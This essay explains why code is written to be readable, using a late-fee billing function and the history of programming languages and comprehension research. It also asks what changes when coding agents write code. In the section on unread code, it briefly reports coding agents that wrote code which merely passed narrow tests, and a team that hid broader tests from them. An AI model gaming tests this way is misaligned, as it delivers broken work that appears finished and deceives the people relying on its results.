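# Readable code: why programs are written for people, and what changes when AI writes them

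## What makes code legible, and who reads it?

Source code is the text of a computer program, written in a programming language such as C, Java or Python. A computer's processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it by fixed rules into machine code, also called a binary. Machine code is a long row of numbers in which each short group makes the processor do one small thing, such as compare two values or skip to another place in the row. People write, store and discuss the source code. It determines what the machine will do, and it also lets people work out what the machine will do, including people who had no part in writing it.

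Until recently, people wrote nearly every program, and they at least read their own code as they typed it. Coding agents have changed this. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes, runs and changes code with little step-by-step direction. Someone asks in plain English for a new feature, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the result and tries again until it works. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the typical engineer at the AI company Anthropic added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, concludes that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

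Code is legible to the extent that a competent person can work out from it what the program does and why. Programs that behave identically can differ greatly in legibility, as even a very small example shows.

### One billing rule in three forms

A company might charge customers a fee of 5% of their balance when a bill is more than 30 days late. A program can apply this rule in six instructions on the type of processor in most desktop computers.

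```
83 FF 1E                   cmp    edi, 30
7E 09                      jle    +9
F2 0F 59 05 0B 00 00 00    mulsd  xmm0, [rip+11]
C3                         ret
0F 57 C0                   xorps  xmm0, xmm0
C3                         ret
```

The left column is the machine code, in a notation that uses the letters A to F as extra digits. The right column is a conventional shorthand for the same instructions, which the computer doesn't use. The names edi and xmm0 refer to storage slots inside the processor. The program compares the number in one slot with 30 (the 1E in the top row). If that number is not greater than 30, the processor jumps nine places ahead, sets the other slot to zero and stops. Otherwise it multiplies the number in the other slot by 5% and stops. The 5% is stored a few places after the six rows, as 9A 99 99 99 99 99 A9 3F.

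An expert could decode this in a few minutes and would then know that the program multiplies something by 0.05 if something else exceeds 30. The same rule in the language C takes less effort:

```
double f(int a, double b) {
    if (a > 30) return b * 0.05;
    return 0;
}
```

This is a function, a unit of code that takes in values and hands one back. The word int marks a whole number and double a number that may have a fraction. The condition now looks like a condition, and 0.05 stands where the multiplication happens. But a and b could be anything. The function might compute a sales commission on orders of more than 30 units, or a surcharge on parcels over 30 kilos. Better names settle the matter:

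```
double lateFee(int daysOverdue, double balance) {
    if (daysOverdue > 30) return balance * 0.05;
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler can turn f and lateFee into the same six instructions, so the machine behaves the same way with both. But someone who reads lateFee knows that the result is a fee and that the 30 counts days, so they can see that the function is wrong if the customer's contract allows 45 days. Nobody could find that error by reading f, because nothing in f connects it to a contract.

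The name also lets a colleague write balance + lateFee(daysOverdue, balance) elsewhere in the billing program without reading the code inside the function. A named unit that people can use without knowing its internal details is an abstraction, and large programs consist of many layers of them. Even with good names, a reader of lateFee cannot tell whether the 30 days come from a law or a manager's preference, or whether the balance already includes last month's fee. A comment, which is a note in the source code that the compiler skips, could answer both questions.

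None of this survives translation into machine code. Decompilers, which try to turn machine code back into source code, have to work without names, comments, and much of the information about each value's type, according to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026). Conditions and loops remain only as jumps. Many different source texts lead to the same machine code, so no fixed procedure can recover the original, as Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*. Conventional decompilers use placeholder names such as uVar1, an example from *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026). Given the six instructions above, such a tool would produce something close to f. An AI model can guess at more descriptive names, perhaps even lateFee, but Kohli and colleagues warn that it may produce clean-looking code that behaves slightly differently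 from the original program.

### Two channels in one text

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) proposes that source code combines two channels. The formal channel determines what the machine does: in the example, the comparison with 30, the multiplication by 0.05 and the order of the steps. The natural channel consists of the names, comments and layout that inform readers, and the difference between f and lateFee lies here. The machine usually ignores this channel, although in Python, for instance, indentation can change what the program does. People read both channels. A function named quicksort, after a standard sorting method, saves a programmer from working through the code step by step, provided that the name is correct.

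The paper also describes the difference between the two audiences in terms of probability. Let m be the meaning a programmer intends and ℓ the text the programmer writes. For a given compiler and processor, ℓ has one interpretation, with probability 1. Human readers rarely compute the meaning that way. They guess from cues, so they could arrive at several meanings, and p(m | ℓ), the probability that they arrive at the intended one, depends on how the programmer chose to write. The name f spreads the probability over fees, commissions and surcharges, while lateFee puts nearly all of it on the right meaning. Familiar constructions in the formal channel also help, so legibility doesn't depend only on names.

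Since the machine treats the variants alike, researchers can change one channel and keep the other fixed. In *NATGEN*, Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) rewrote ordinary programs without changing their behaviour, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, inserting lines that can never run, or renaming a variable from high to var_2. They then trained an AI model to restore the originals. It succeeded 99% of the time with the useless lines and 40% of the time with the renamed variables. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-channel account, because a line that can never run can be detected in the formal channel, while a lost name has to be inferred from information outside it.

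Casalnuovo and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that programmers write with human readers in mind. Programmers settle on a few conventional ways of writing an expression even where the machine would accept many, and they prefer i+1 to 1+i. They may do this because they want to be understood or because conventional code is easier to produce, and the paper leaves open which reason matters more.

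Nothing forces the channels to agree. If someone renames lateFee to earlyDiscount, the program still charges customers 5%. If someone changes the 30 to 60 but doesn't update the comment above it, the comment becomes false and the compiler gives no warning. Casalnuovo and colleagues regard such mismatches as strong signs of confusing or defective code, and propose that tools search for them.

### The readers and what they need

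The author is usually the first person to read a piece of code, and often reads it again later. Casalnuovo and colleagues mention this as a reason for programmers to write conventionally. An author who returns to the code months later mostly needs a reminder of what it was for.

In code review, a colleague reads a change before it goes into use. Under Google's *Code Review Developer Guide*, reviewers should consider, among other things, whether another developer could easily understand and use the code in future. Besides catching errors, review gives people an occasion to talk. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study that sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects, while the rest were about things like teaching, context and better approaches. The programmer Armin Ronacher worries about losing these conversations, since developers who each direct their own agent need not talk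 to one another or get to know the code they are changing.

Maintainers read the code later, perhaps after the author has left the company. Suppose a new law caps late fees at 3%. The maintainer has to find every place that uses the 5% rate, including places that do not use lateFee, and judge what else the change will affect. For this work, knowing why the code does something matters more than knowing what it does. If the 30 days come from an old agreement with one large customer and no comment records it, the maintainer cannot learn that from the code.

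A security auditor has to consider that code may be malicious. The US standards agency NIST recommends in *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), its draft guidance on secure software, that expert reviewers check code for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other malicious content. This means an auditor cannot trust the natural channel. A dishonest programmer could add a line to lateFee that waives the fee whenever the balance ends in 17 cents, and the function's name would give no hint of the change. The auditor needs the whole formal channel and often has nothing else, since people who analyse malicious software or another company's product often start from the binary. NIST covers that case with a separate practice, testing executable code.

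Regulators seldom read the code themselves, so they depend on somebody at the company being able to trace the software's behaviour back to a decision. A consumer-protection agency investigating late fees, for example, would want to know whether the company charged people on day 30 or day 31, whether that matches the contract, and who approved it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that development without human review disrupts how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

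AI models are the newest readers of code. A coding agent has to read existing code before it can change it. In *Evolving programming languages in the AI era* (2026), José Valim, who created the Elixir language, treats agents as users of programming languages in their own right and considers how tools should adapt to them. Experiments that remove good names from code can test whether agents depend on them as people do.

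### Unintelligible, unread, or without source code

Arguments about AI-written code tend to treat three situations as one: people cannot understand the code, people could understand the code but do not read it, and the software has no source code. Each can occur without the others.

Whether people can understand a piece of code depends mostly on the effort it takes. An expert can work out six instructions in minutes, but not six million. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Nir Shavit forecasts that AI models will come to write programs that are largely incomprehensible to people. But AI may also reduce the effort of understanding code. In *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, Huntley (2026) presents a function in the programming language Haskell with every helpful name removed, along with an AI model's plain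 explanation that it reverses a string of letters and then sorts them alphabetically. The explanation correctly describes what the code does, but reversing the letters has no effect on the result if they are then sorted, and the code alone can't establish why anyone included that step. The example is also weak evidence about large and unusual systems, because it is tiny and sorting is among the most familiar tasks in programming.

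Code can be clear even if nobody reads it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by a co-founder of the security infrastructure company StrongDM, describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review the code. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who had seen a demonstration, used the term "Dark Factory" for this way of working, after plants where robots need no lights. Anyone at the company could still open a file and might find it well organised. But the team gives up having a reader who could catch the agents' shortcuts. McCarthy recounts that early on the agents wrote code that merely passed narrow tests. If the only test of lateFee were a balance of $200 at 40 days, a function that always returned 10 would pass, but a person reading it would see the problem at once. The team responded with broader tests of the software's behaviour, many of them stored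 where the agents could not tailor their code to them, but people still did not review the code.

Software that never had source code is the most speculative of these, though old programs whose source has been lost are common. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* relays a proposal to translate plain-English requests directly into a low-level language that people would not try to read. Programmers would change the software by adjusting the request and generating it again. In the billing example, there would be a sentence about late fees and something like the six instructions, with no readable code in between to compare with either. Cass, who raised the idea, conceded that such programs would be inscrutable, though people could still divide them into units and test each one.

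These cases need different remedies. A company can deal with unread code by giving someone time to read it. More time does not help with code that nobody can understand, which requires a simpler program or a trustworthy explanation. Where there is no source code, someone must first reconstruct a text to read. StrongDM's practice also does not support Shavit's forecast, because deciding not to read code is no evidence of what a reader would find.

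Some people think readable code is indispensable, arguing that people can answer for a program only if someone can follow the text that determines its behaviour. Others consider that text a convenience for human programmers that loses its purpose once machines write and repair the code. Huntley, McCarthy and others would have people focus instead on explanations, specifications (statements of what a program must do), tests or proofs. Their case depends on whether these catch what a reader of the code would have caught.

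## Did programming languages evolve so that people could read what machines do?

Some people who expect readable code to lose its purpose argue from history. *Building the Programming Language of the Future*, a March 2026 essay from Manhattan Metric, argues that programming languages exist only because people needed to make sense of circuits. Those circuits grew from 18,000 vacuum tubes in ENIAC, an early computer, to more than 100 billion transistors in a modern processor. The essay concludes that if AI now produces code faster than people can understand it, the problem is the code rather than the AI.

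The essay takes its premise from *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Abelson and Sussman's textbook for MIT's introductory course. In the *Preface to the First Edition*, they advised programmers to write "for people to read, and only incidentally for machines to execute". That advice doesn't explain why people built programming languages. Better evidence is what the languages' builders said they wanted and which of their inventions other programmers adopted.

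### Names in place of numbers

Programmers in the early 1950s mostly wrote machine code or something close to it. Backus (1976) recalls in *Programming in America* that they had to fit a program and its data into a tiny memory and use every trick they knew to make the program fast enough to justify the cost of running it. Grace Hopper, who programmed the US Navy's Mark I computer during the Second World War, later worked in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. In her *Keynote Address* (Hopper, 1978), she said she had started subtracting in octal in her own chequebook, which then didn't balance for three months.

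Symbolic assembly language made programs somewhat easier to read and write. The programmer writes short words for instructions and names for places in the program, and a program called an assembler replaces them with numbers. In the machine code of the billing program, the jump that skips the fee is 7E 09, where 09 is the distance. In assembly language, the programmer can write jle noFee instead and put the label noFee in front of the instruction where the processor should continue. A reader can see where the jump leads and what it is for, but no longer sees the exact position of everything in memory. The programmer also doesn't have to recalculate the distance after inserting an instruction, because the assembler does it.

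Subroutines are pieces of program that do one job, such as computing a sine, and that other programs can reuse. Hopper and her colleagues at first kept them in notebooks and copied them by hand, adding the right amount to every address. Programmers were "lousy adders" and equally bad copyists, who sometimes copied a B as a 13. Since the computer was good at both tasks, Hopper had it do them. Between October 1951 and May 1952 she wrote A-0, which she called a compiler because it compiled programs out of a library. The programmer listed a "call word" for each subroutine along with its inputs and results, and A-0 fetched the subroutines and joined them.

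The notation in Hopper's *The Education of a Computer* (1952) was still crude, but a person could follow the mathematics in it. To program the formula y = e^(−x²) sin cx, the mathematician breaks it into steps (square x, take the exponential, multiply x by c, take the sine, multiply the results) and writes a code for each, such as amc for "arithmetic, multiplication by a constant" and ts0 for a sine. The list of codes does not show how the machine carries out the steps. Hopper presented this as an advantage, because the mathematician would not even need to know the computer's instruction code.

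Hopper's main reasons were speed and cost. Programming would take hours rather than weeks, and she noted that vice-presidents were starting to notice its cost. She wrote A-0 for UNIVAC I, which did 3,000 additions a second where Mark I had done three, and programmers had not sped up to match. In 1978 she said that the aim had been to get correct programs and answers faster, and that developing a language had not been a primary purpose. She did want to serve "plain, ordinary people" with problems to solve, and thought that language designers had since somewhat lost track of them.

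### FORTRAN and COBOL

John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, which went into use in 1957 and let scientists write formulas much as they would on paper. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981), he says economics was one of his main motives. A computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and finding errors took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

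Backus says that the team made up the language as they went along. They thought the hard part was translating it into machine code that ran about as fast as code written by hand. Readable notations already existed. Knuth and Trabb Pardo, in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, trace high-level languages back to one that Konrad Zuse designed in 1945, and by 1954 Laning and Zierler at MIT had a working compiler that accepted algebraic formulas. But their system made programs run about ten times slower. Backus feared that scientists would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, and decades later he still believed that inefficient machine code would have seriously delayed the spread of such languages. If he was right, readability alone was not enough to get people to use a language.

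It did contribute to the savings, however. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give this line as a complete program for one solution of a quadratic equation, apart from reading the input and printing the result:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

An asterisk means multiplication, a double asterisk a power, and SQRTF a square root. Anyone who remembers the formula from school can check the line against it. The team also describe a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote 47 statements in four hours, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, but by studying it he traced the error to one of his statements without having to print out the machine's memory. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The team concede that an example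 chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure of it, but George Ryckman, who reported on FORTRAN as a user, found similar savings. Coding effort fell by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with assembly language, and the overall cost of a typical job fell by 2½ to 1. Part of that saving plausibly came from easier reading, since a mistake is easier to find in 47 statements than in 1,000 instructions.

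A few of the design decisions were meant for readers. Backus explains that the compiler ignored spaces partly so that programmers could lay out their code more readably, although the team also knew that the people who punched programs onto cards often miscounted blanks. The team ruled out most formulas that mixed whole numbers with numbers that can have a fractional part, because they thought users should be aware when the machine had to convert between the two. Their 1954 report made no special provision for finding errors in formulas, and suggested that someone check a program by reading the FORTRAN text and working out what problem it solved.

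Meanwhile, the machine code disappeared from programmers' view. When the team examined the first compiled fragments in 1956, they were often astonished to find jumps that matched nothing in the source code and formulas that the compiler had rearranged beyond recognition. Whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain each change, but ordinary users had no such colleague to ask and little reason to ask as long as the results were right.

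For business programs, Hopper's group developed FLOW-MATIC, which became one of the main inputs to the language COBOL. The cover of Sperry Rand's *FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958) sets the phrase "COMPARE PRODUCT NO. (A)" beside the sort of number codes it was to replace. A sample program with notes by Critical Code Studies reads an inventory file and a price file and compares their product numbers, and somebody from the stock department could probably follow it. However, the part of a FLOW-MATIC program that defined the data did not look like English, as Wikipedia's *FLOW-MATIC* points out. In COBOL the late-fee rule might read:

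```
IF DAYS-OVERDUE IS GREATER THAN 30
    MULTIPLY BALANCE BY 0.05 GIVING LATE-FEE.
```

A manager can read this and agree with it even though it may be wrong. If another part of the program defines LATE-FEE as a five-digit whole number, the fee on $255 will be $12 instead of $12.75. And if a bill is not overdue, these lines don't change LATE-FEE, so it may still contain the previous customer's fee. To write the rule correctly, or to notice either mistake, a person has to know how the machine stores data and in what order it does things, and they can't learn that from the English words. COBOL programming became a profession of its own rather than something managers did.

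### Dijkstra's case against the jump

FORTRAN programmers controlled the order of steps largely through jumps to numbered statements. In an example by Backus and colleagues, the line IF (ARG-ALPHA(I)) 4, 3, 3 sends the machine to statement 4 if ARG is smaller than ALPHA(I), and otherwise to statement 3. A reader has to go and look for those statements. Many later languages also had a general jump, usually called go to. Suppose that the billing program adds up the late fees of all customers. With jumps, this could look as follows in C:

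```
    i = 0;
    total = 0;
next:
    if (i >= count) goto done;
    total = total + lateFee(days[i], balance[i]);
    i = i + 1;
    goto next;
done:
    report(total);
```

Here i is a counter that picks out one customer after another, starting from 0, and count is the number of customers. A structured loop does the same without a go to:

```
    i = 0;
    total = 0;
    while (i < count) {
        total = total + lateFee(days[i], balance[i]);
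        i = i + 1;
    }
    report(total);
```

A compiler can turn both versions into the same instructions, including jumps, but a reader of the structured version can see at a glance which lines the machine repeats and for how long.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968) that a program's text should correspond as closely as possible to the process that takes place when the machine runs it. The programmer writes the text, but it is the process that has to be correct, and people are rather bad at picturing processes that unfold in time. They are fairly good at understanding fixed relations, so a close correspondence lets them use the text to understand the process.

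He then asked what we need to know to say how far a process has got, so that if someone stopped the machine after an arbitrary step, they could bring another run to exactly the same point. If the program is a plain list of steps, perhaps with some conditions, it's enough to point to a place in the text. Inside a function, we also need to know which call the machine is carrying out, so we need a pointer for each call under way. Inside a loop, we also need the number of the current repetition. Dijkstra regarded these values as coordinates, which follow from the text and the course of the run rather than from the programmer's choice.

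We need coordinates because the meaning of a variable depends on how far the process has got. Dijkstra's example is a program that counts the people in an initially empty room by adding 1 to n whenever someone enters. After someone enters but before the program adds 1, n is one less than the number of people in the room. Anyone relying on n has to be able to say at which points it is correct.

In the structured billing loop this is easy. Whenever the machine reaches the line with `while`, `total` contains the fees of the first `i` customers. Suppose someone adds a correction routine to the version with jumps, hundreds of lines away, that repairs a wrong balance, sets `i` back to 0 and jumps to `next` to redo the sum. The jump skips the line `total = 0`, so the old fees stay in `total`. When the machine reaches `next` and `i` is 3, `total` may contain the fees of three customers, or those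 plus all the fees from an earlier round. A reader of the nine lines above cannot tell which, because nothing in them shows that the program can also reach `next` from somewhere else. Counting every step since the start would still describe the machine's progress, but Dijkstra points out that such a count does not help find the moments when a variable has a particular meaning.

Dijkstra concluded that languages above the level of machine code should have no go to statement. He supported this with reasoning and his observation that good programmers used fewer jumps, but he reported no measurements. Jacopini seemed to have proved that programs can always do without jumps, but Dijkstra advised against removing them mechanically because the result would not necessarily be easier to follow. Wulf, in *A Case Against the GOTO*, accepted that some jumps are harmless, but argued that these fall into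 a few kinds and that a language can offer a special construct for each. The public debate was often cruder. Wordyard (2006) quotes Dijkstra's recollection that the editor, Niklaus Wirth, had invented the title "The goto statement considered harmful", and that many who cited the letter had seen only the title.

Structured programming is better evidence than FORTRAN for the claim that languages exist for people, because the processor gains nothing from it. Compilers can gain from it, though, because they, like people, have to work out from a program's text what will happen when it runs. According to Backus, the first FORTRAN compiler produced its most efficient code for working through tables only if the programmer had written the loop with a DO statement, because tracking a counter that changed in other ways was not practical.

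### Dividing a program so that people can skip most of it

A structured loop helps someone read a page of code, but someone changing one thing in a program of several hundred pages would prefer not to read most of them. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, considered how to divide a program so that they wouldn't have to. He used "module" to mean a piece of the work that one person or group could take responsibility for.

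His example is a program that makes an index of titles or other lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so that "War and Peace" also yields "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". Then it prints all these versions, called circular shifts, in alphabetical order, so someone who remembers only the word "Peace" can find the title under P.

Parnas expected most programmers to make each step (input, shifting, sorting and output) a module, with a master module to run them in order. The modules share data through tables in memory. The input module packs the characters four to a memory cell and records where each line begins. The shifting module describes every shift by a line number and a starting address, the sorting module puts these descriptions in order, and the output module uses them to find and print the text. The shifting, sorting and output modules all depend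 on how the input module stores the lines.

He proposed to begin instead with a list of difficult decisions and decisions that might change, and to give each to one module that hides it from the others. He called this information hiding. In this design, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. The other modules read the text by calling its functions, such as CHAR. If War and Peace is line 1, then CHAR(1,3,2) gives the second character of its third word, which is e. The shifting module offers a similar function that treats each shift as a line, and the rest of the program does not depend on whether the module has stored the shifts or works them out on request. The sorting module has a function ITH, and ITH(1) gives the number of the shift that comes first in alphabetical order.

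Parnas then went through five changes that the owner of such a program might want, and asked which modules someone would have to rewrite.

| Decision that changes | One module per step | One module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a cell | Every module | Line storage |
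| Describing the shifts by an index instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

The two designs could use the same methods throughout and even produce identical machine code. Parnas writes that "the runnable representation need only be used for running". People use other representations to change, document and understand the program, and the designs differ only in those. This is like the difference between f and lateFee, but across a whole program, and it is the clearest case in this history of an abstraction that exists for people.

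The evidence for it is uneven. Anyone can verify the table by going through the two designs, but Parnas called his view that the information-hiding design is also easier to understand a "subjective judgment". He argued that in the step-by-step design, a reader of the output module has to know something about input, shifting and sorting. But he had only used the alternative in class projects, and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. He also warned that the information-hiding design would run more slowly if the machine had to call a function for every character. To avoid this, he wanted a tool that would insert the function's instructions wherever the program needs them. The boundaries that help people might then disappear from the machine code.

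The reader can understand one module by itself, but cannot tell from CHAR(1,3,2) whether the character comes straight from memory or from a slow tape. The *Preface to the First Edition* of Abelson and Sussman's book recommends the same trade-off. They wanted students to be able to read a well-written 50-page program and to "know what not to read".

### Notation for thinking and programs as essays

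Kenneth Iverson's language APL began without a machine. Iverson (1979), in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, explains that he wanted a clear and precise notation for writing and teaching, and that APL became a programming language only after several years of use. In APL, ⍳5 produces the numbers 1 2 3 4 5, and +/⍳5 adds them up to 15. If we write the same numbers in reverse underneath, each pair adds up to 6. Five pairs make 30, and half of that is 15. This leads to a rule for any N:

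```
+/⍳N  equals  ((N+1)×N)÷2
```

Replacing + with × gives ×/⍳5, the product of the same numbers, which is 120. Iverson called this suggestivity, meaning that the form of one expression suggests others that may be useful elsewhere. He also wanted a notation to express problems easily, need few symbols and rules, suit formal proofs, and keep details in the background. The expression +/ does not show the loop or the counter i from the billing example.

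Iverson's account supports the idea that languages serve people, but he had in mind people thinking through a problem, which is not quite the same as reading somebody else's program. He also believed that machines had improved notation. The meaning of a mathematical symbol can vary with the author and the context, whereas a programming language has to be unambiguous and a computer can run it.

How readable a programming language is depends partly on what its readers already know, so languages could not simply become more readable for everyone as they developed. APL looks forbidding to anyone who hasn't learned it. *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991), an IBM article on APL, quotes the mathematician Whitehead's remark that "nothing is more incomprehensible than symbolism we do not understand". COBOL looks familiar but can mislead readers.

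Donald Knuth took the idea of writing for people furthest in *Literate Programming* (1984), where he suggested that programmers should see their main task as "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". In his WEB system, the programmer writes a single file that mixes explanations with pieces of code, in whatever order is easiest to understand. One program, WEAVE, turns the file into a typeset document. Another, TANGLE, removes the explanations and puts the code in the order the compiler requires. TANGLE's output is a dense block of capital letters that Knuth described as "not intended for human consumption", although it is still Pascal source code.

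Knuth's example program prints the first thousand prime numbers. At one step it takes a number from its table of primes and squares it. In the text beside this step, Knuth asks how we know that the program has already filled in that place in the table. It would not have done so if the gap between two neighbouring primes were large enough, but he cites a theorem that rules out such gaps: each prime is less than twice the one before it. The code for this step contains only a multiplication, and a reader could study it for a long time without realising that its correctness depends on a theorem.

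If programming languages had developed mainly to benefit readers, we might expect programmers to have widely adopted literate programming. Albert, in *Paper of the Week*, judged that it probably had not caught on as Knuth had hoped, although it had a small and very dedicated following. FORTRAN saved work for the person writing the program, whereas literate programming requires more writing, and much of the benefit goes to people who read the program later. The comparison is only suggestive, because Knuth found that literate programming made his own programs better, and because there were other obstacles, such as having to know a typesetting language as well as a programming language. But the comparison fits an explanation in which programmers most readily adopted what made their own work easier.

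### Which version of the claim survives

Languages also had uses that require no human reader. One is portability, which lets a company move its billing program to a different make of computer without rewriting it. Backus and his team did not foresee that languages almost identical to theirs would run on other manufacturers' machines, but COBOL's designers did want portability. A common language makes programs portable only if different compilers treat it alike, and the Navy later had Hopper supervise the development of tests for COBOL.

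Another is automatic error checking. Backus and colleagues describe how the FORTRAN compiler could list the statements that broke the rules of the language, with the type of error in each. Backus later admitted that these checks were weak in the first release, because the team had hoped FORTRAN would virtually eliminate debugging. Later languages often require programmers to declare more about their data, which helps both compilers and readers. The word int in lateFee, for instance, shows readers that a whole number is expected, and lets a compiler report an error if someone supplies a customer's name instead of the number of days. We cannot infer from such a word whether its inventors cared more about helping readers or compilers.

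The claim that languages exist only so that people can make sense of machines is too strong, because cost motivated Hopper and Backus at least as much, and readable notations existed for years before FORTRAN made one efficient enough for wide use. There is good support for the weaker claim that most of what distinguishes programming languages from machine code makes up for human limitations. People make mistakes when they copy, cannot keep a thousand instructions in mind, and find it hard to picture how a process unfolds over time. The processor has none of these problems and would run either of Parnas's designs.

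But languages mostly dealt with these limitations by giving people something else to read. The FORTRAN programmer with the 47 statements read what he had asked the machine to do, and relied on the compiler to make the 1,000 instructions match. With each new layer, fewer people looked at the one below, and more depended on the translation between them. If AI models write the code, the savings that persuaded people to use FORTRAN are no longer a reason to prefer readable code. Dijkstra's and Parnas's reasons still apply as long as people have to find a program's errors or decide how to change it.

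## How do people come to understand a program?

Dijkstra and Parnas relied on reasoning and their own experience to judge what makes a program easy to understand. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists began to test such judgements, usually by giving programmers a short piece of code and a task. The results matter to employers because programmers spend so much of their day trying to understand programs. In *Measuring program comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded how 78 professional developers on seven projects used their computers over 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of that time on comprehension, which included reading web pages and documents as well as code. Senior developers spent a significantly smaller share than junior ones. The 58% is an estimate, because the researchers had to infer from on-screen activity when someone was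 trying to understand something.

### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that people understand a program by guessing what it does and then looking for evidence. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes the steps. The reader forms a general guess as soon as they know anything about the program, and its name is often enough. Someone who opens the billing program might start with "this program produces invoices". They then make narrower guesses, such as that it must look up what each customer owes and may add a fee to late bills. Eventually a guess is specific enough to check, and the reader scans the code for beacons, visible details that usually indicate a particular operation. If the reader finds them, they treat those lines as explained and return to a guess they haven't yet confirmed. They have understood the program completely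 when they have found code for every guess and a purpose for every line.

A typical beacon is the exchange of two values inside a pair of loops, as in this piece of C:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1)
    for (j = 0; j < n - 1; j = j + 1)
        if (a[j] > a[j+1]) {
            t = a[j];  a[j] = a[j+1];  a[j+1] = t;
        }
```

Here a is a list of n numbers, and a[j] is the number at position j. The code goes through the list repeatedly and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. An experienced programmer who sees the swap will conclude that the code sorts the list, and may read no further. Stopping there saves time but can hide mistakes. If the second line had n - 2 instead of n - 1, the last number would never move, and a reader who had decided that this was a sort could easily miss the error.

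Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether beacons matter by having programmers study a program briefly and then write down what they remembered. According to Tiemens, experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. The novices' figures are less informative than they look, because novices tended to remember the beginning of the program, while many beacons were deep inside it, and because the other lines included easy ones that contained only a word like "begin". The experts' results are what we would expect if they used beacons to understand the program, but remembering a line doesn't prove that they used it that way.

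The rest of Brooks's model has less support. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995), which compares six models, lists self-observation as the evidence behind it. The paper also disagrees that readers always work down from a general guess. Nancy Pennington had found that programmers reading code that was new to them worked out the order of the steps first, and only then what the steps represented in the real world. They would see that a line subtracts `sold` from `pcboards` before they thought of it as reducing the stock of circuit boards. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed programmers switching between working down from a guess and building up from the code. Someone reading line by line might recognise a sort, guess what the whole program does, look for confirmation, and go back to reading line by line when they reached unfamiliar code.

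Tiemens notes that people can rarely think of many explanations for the same behaviour, so when the code doesn't fit their guess, they tend to reinterpret the code rather than give up the guess. This makes errors harder to find. For example, a reader who knows that a program prints numbers in ascending order will keep believing it sorts them even after failing to find a sort.

### Conventions and expert readers

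If readers depend on expectations, unusual code should cause them trouble even if it is correct. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich suggested that experts know standard program fragments, called plans, and conventions for combining them, called rules of discourse. One plan is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in a loop. Typical rules are that a variable's name should reflect its function, that a program should contain no code that can never run, and that one piece of code should not do two jobs in a way that is hard to notice.

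An averaging program shows how code can break these rules and still work. Suppose the user types in numbers and enters 0 to stop. Normally the counter starts at 0 and the program counts only the numbers before the final 0. But if the loop also counts that 0, the programmer can start the counter at −1 and get the same average.

Soloway and Ehrlich gave people conventional and unconventional versions of programs with one line missing. According to Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge*, participants had to fill in the line that best completed the program, without being told what the program was for. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, a 2015 review, lists the participants as 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry. Experts did better than novices, and both groups did better on the conventional versions. The experts' advantage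 was smaller on the unconventional versions, where they tended to give the conventional answer even though it was wrong, as a reader of the averaging program might write 0 where it needs −1.

This suggests that skill in reading code is partly knowledge of how other programmers write. Détienne's own experiments show the same thing at a finer scale. She showed experienced programmers a program written in Pascal one instruction at a time and asked what they expected next. When they saw that a variable called I was a whole number, they inferred that it was a counter and that a loop would follow. When they saw it start at 1, they expected a line that added 1 to it. However, in an experiment by Beth Adelson that Détienne also discusses, experts grouped pieces of code only partly by what the code did, and partly by similarities in how it worked.

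### How much do names help?

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt tested whether descriptive names, like lateFee in the billing example, help programmers more than short ones like f. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in short pieces of code. Every developer worked with code that used whole words, abbreviations and single letters as names. The developers found defects 19% faster with whole words than with the other two, and abbreviations were no better than single letters.

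That is a modest gain, and *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises other research in which different variable names made no significant difference to how well people could modify the same functions. In a survey from the same research, people strongly associated certain letters with certain types and meanings. The two sets of results are compatible if what matters is whether the reader can predict the meaning from the name. Détienne's programmers understood I immediately because nearly everybody uses it for a counter, but the b in f has no such fixed meaning.

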